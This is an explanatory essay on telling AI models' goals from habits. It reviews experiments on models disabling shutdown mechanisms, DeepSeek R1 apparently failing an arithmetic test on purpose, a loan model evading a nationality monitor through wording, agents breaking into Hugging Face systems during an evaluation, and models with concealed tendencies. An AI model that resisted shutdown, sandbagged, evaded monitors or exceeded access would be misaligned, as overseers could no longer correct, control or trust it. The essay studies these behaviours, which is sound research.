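Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may be trying to mislead her, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, she can let the dog see that she doubts it. If the dog was whining to make her believe something, it should now try something else. If it keeps whining, this suggests conditioned deception. She should still open the door at first, because a dog acting from habit will also stop whining once it no longer works.

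The same reasoning applies to models. Researchers trained one model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. It is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Another model assessed loan applications in training that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues expect that this is a habit, since the training was so narrow, but they say it needs investigation. A researcher could tell the model that the monitor is gone. If the model had been choosing its words to fool the monitor, it might now mention nationality openly, whereas a habit should persist.

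Research on apes shows what can go wrong without such controls. In the 1970s, several groups tried to teach apes human language, and some reported striking successes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to his teachers' prompts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on whether AI systems scheme risks repeating that field's mistakes, such as relying on anecdotes and ascribing human traits too quickly.

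An experiment can cue a model much as Nim's teachers cued him. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) describes a test in which a model must report on every file in a directory. One file contains a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, which advises leaving that file out to avoid "corrective training". If the model omits the file, its goal may be to avoid retraining, or it may only be following the note's advice.

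### Did the models want to survive?

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One explanation is that o3's goal was to survive, and another is that its goal was to finish the problems.

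Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated this in 2025 with a similar set-up, which they describe in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The model had to run a command repeatedly to collect problems, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, a message warned that running it again would shut the model down, so complying meant failing the task. They counted a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. Looking through the files first counted as non-compliance, although Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

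| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown message may appear and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Told this, and also that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

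In the second condition, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The last condition is the most informative about motive, and it works like the experiments Kenton and colleagues use to separate ends from means. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. Gemini stopped resisting once a shutdown no longer interfered with the task, which suggests it had resisted only to complete the task.

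The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in tests of 500 runs. However, Palisade still found some resistance with its own clarified instructions, which Google DeepMind confirmed worked less well. The perfect scores also don't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of complying 1,000 times in a row.

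A model might also have a mild preference for survival that it overrides when instructions are clear. The threat to wipe the model would reveal such a preference only if the model believed it, and Gemini often seemed to doubt it. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and 89 per cent of those with one, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The experiments therefore undermine the evidence that these models wanted to survive, but do not prove that they didn't.

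Palisade's researchers also think that the resistance came mainly from a drive to complete the task. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One critic replied to Rajamanoharan and Nanda that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, so a drive to complete tasks is worrying in itself. One of the investigators answered that the model may have been reasoning only about the task in front of it, and that the results are not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. The critic and the investigator agree about what happened in these runs. Researchers could learn more by giving a model a goal through further training and then threatening it with shutdown when it has no instructions to complete a task.

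*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* reports a similar result from a later experiment. DeepSeek R1 seemed to fail an arithmetic test on purpose after reading that models scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have some of their training undone. It scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, although it could answer nearly every question. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted it to qualify for deployment. When the researchers made the user's intent clearer in two ways, the rate fell to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent, close to what ordinary errors would produce. But one of the changes was a comment telling models to ignore the passage about consequences, which could have either cleared up a misunderstanding or made the model disregard consequences it cared about.

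### Several motives at once

Changing one feature at a time can also reveal a mixture of motives. In an experiment in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found that the main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they also removed several other possible reasons for a warning, such as legal risk and harm to investors.

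The recipient also mattered. The model disclosed the problem 88 per cent of the time when writing to the company's board, but only 23 per cent when writing to a regulator and 11 per cent when writing to a landlord. If its only goal had been to expose the abuse, it should have told the regulator at least as often as the board. A goal of protecting the minority therefore explains only part of its behaviour.

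The model cited many motives at once, so its own account was little help. Removing the ethical details made the biggest difference, although ethics was not the reason it gave most often. Models can also conceal what drives them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with tendencies they don't admit to when asked directly, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation.

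Investigators also have to infer agents' goals outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

Instead of explaining one action, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a pattern across thousands of choices. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

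$$P(\text{choose } x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the average utilities are the same.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Choosing each preference at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, some of them disturbing. By their calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

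They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, to allow for the effect of order. This is reasonable, but it can hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between the two outcomes, when it may have no attitude to either. The way an outcome is described may also affect the choice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for this by rewording a choice between two medical treatment programmes, one of which saves 100 people for certain. If a model's choice changed when the facts stayed the same, it would be hard to say that it preferred one outcome to the other.

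Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. After discarding unclear examples, they had 100 "ladders" of seven versions. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the first outcome gets better, so its rate of choosing the ladder statement should never fall from one step to the next. The table shows how often this held for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

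| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every size, but the standard model was less coherent than the smaller Mini. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. But the test is strict, because one fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If a model had an independent 10 per cent chance of a fall at each of the six steps, it would pass only about 53 per cent of the time ($0.9^6$). So a model with mostly orderly preferences could still fail nearly half the time.

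Even perfectly coherent choices may have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models chose coherently. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each model was told that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome each model had been offered.

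Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

One objection is that many of the comparisons were between saving one group of people and saving another, and a person who slightly preferred one group might still write equally good essays for both. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But they did respond to some consequences, since their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. That could be because they cared about the harm, or because training had given them a habit of responding to harmful requests this way, like the dog's habit of whining.

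In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think that language models have the representations, but that it remains open whether they have the dispositions. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to doubt that models have stable dispositions, at least for the preferences tested.

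### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

Failure to reach a goal is also ambiguous, since the agent may not be trying or may not know how to succeed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by looking inside a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the whole of a grid as text and told it to move one square at a time to a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

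In open grids, all the model's moves were on a shortest route, but in the most maze-like ones only 66.6 per cent were. It would be odd to infer that its desire to reach the goal was weaker in a maze. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

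Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A tendency to seek the key serves no purpose in this task, but an observer who ascribes it to the model will predict its mistakes better than one who ascribes only the aim of reaching the goal.

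The researchers trained probes, small networks designed to read information from a model's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the grid. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at locating walls but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers used this probe to map the grid as the model seemed to represent it, then checked the model's moves against that map.

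On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about where the goal was. A purely behavioural score cannot provide this evidence.

This evidence has weaknesses. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real grid also fitted slightly more of the model's behaviour than the decoded map did (about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the most likely square for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

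Other probes found traces of a plan, but what they could decode depended on whether the model had already reasoned about its move. Before it reasoned, a probe could predict all five of its next moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After it reasoned, accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, but the map became harder to decode.

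A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map did not affect the model's moves. Its moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. So they have not yet shown that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

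A model can also represent a goal's location without wanting to reach it. A model asked only to describe the grid might represent the marked square just as clearly as one asked to reach it. Examining a model's internals can reveal a false belief that explains a failure, but an observer still needs to know how the representation affects the model's choice of actions. Beliefs and plans alone do not determine what an agent values.

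Some goals may not correspond to any single internal state. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often wins by a particular tactic, although nothing in it represents that tactic and each move comes from a separate search. A probe for the tactic might find nothing, but an opponent who expected the tactic would play better. Similarly, a goal may help predict what a language model will do even if a probe fails to find that goal inside the model.
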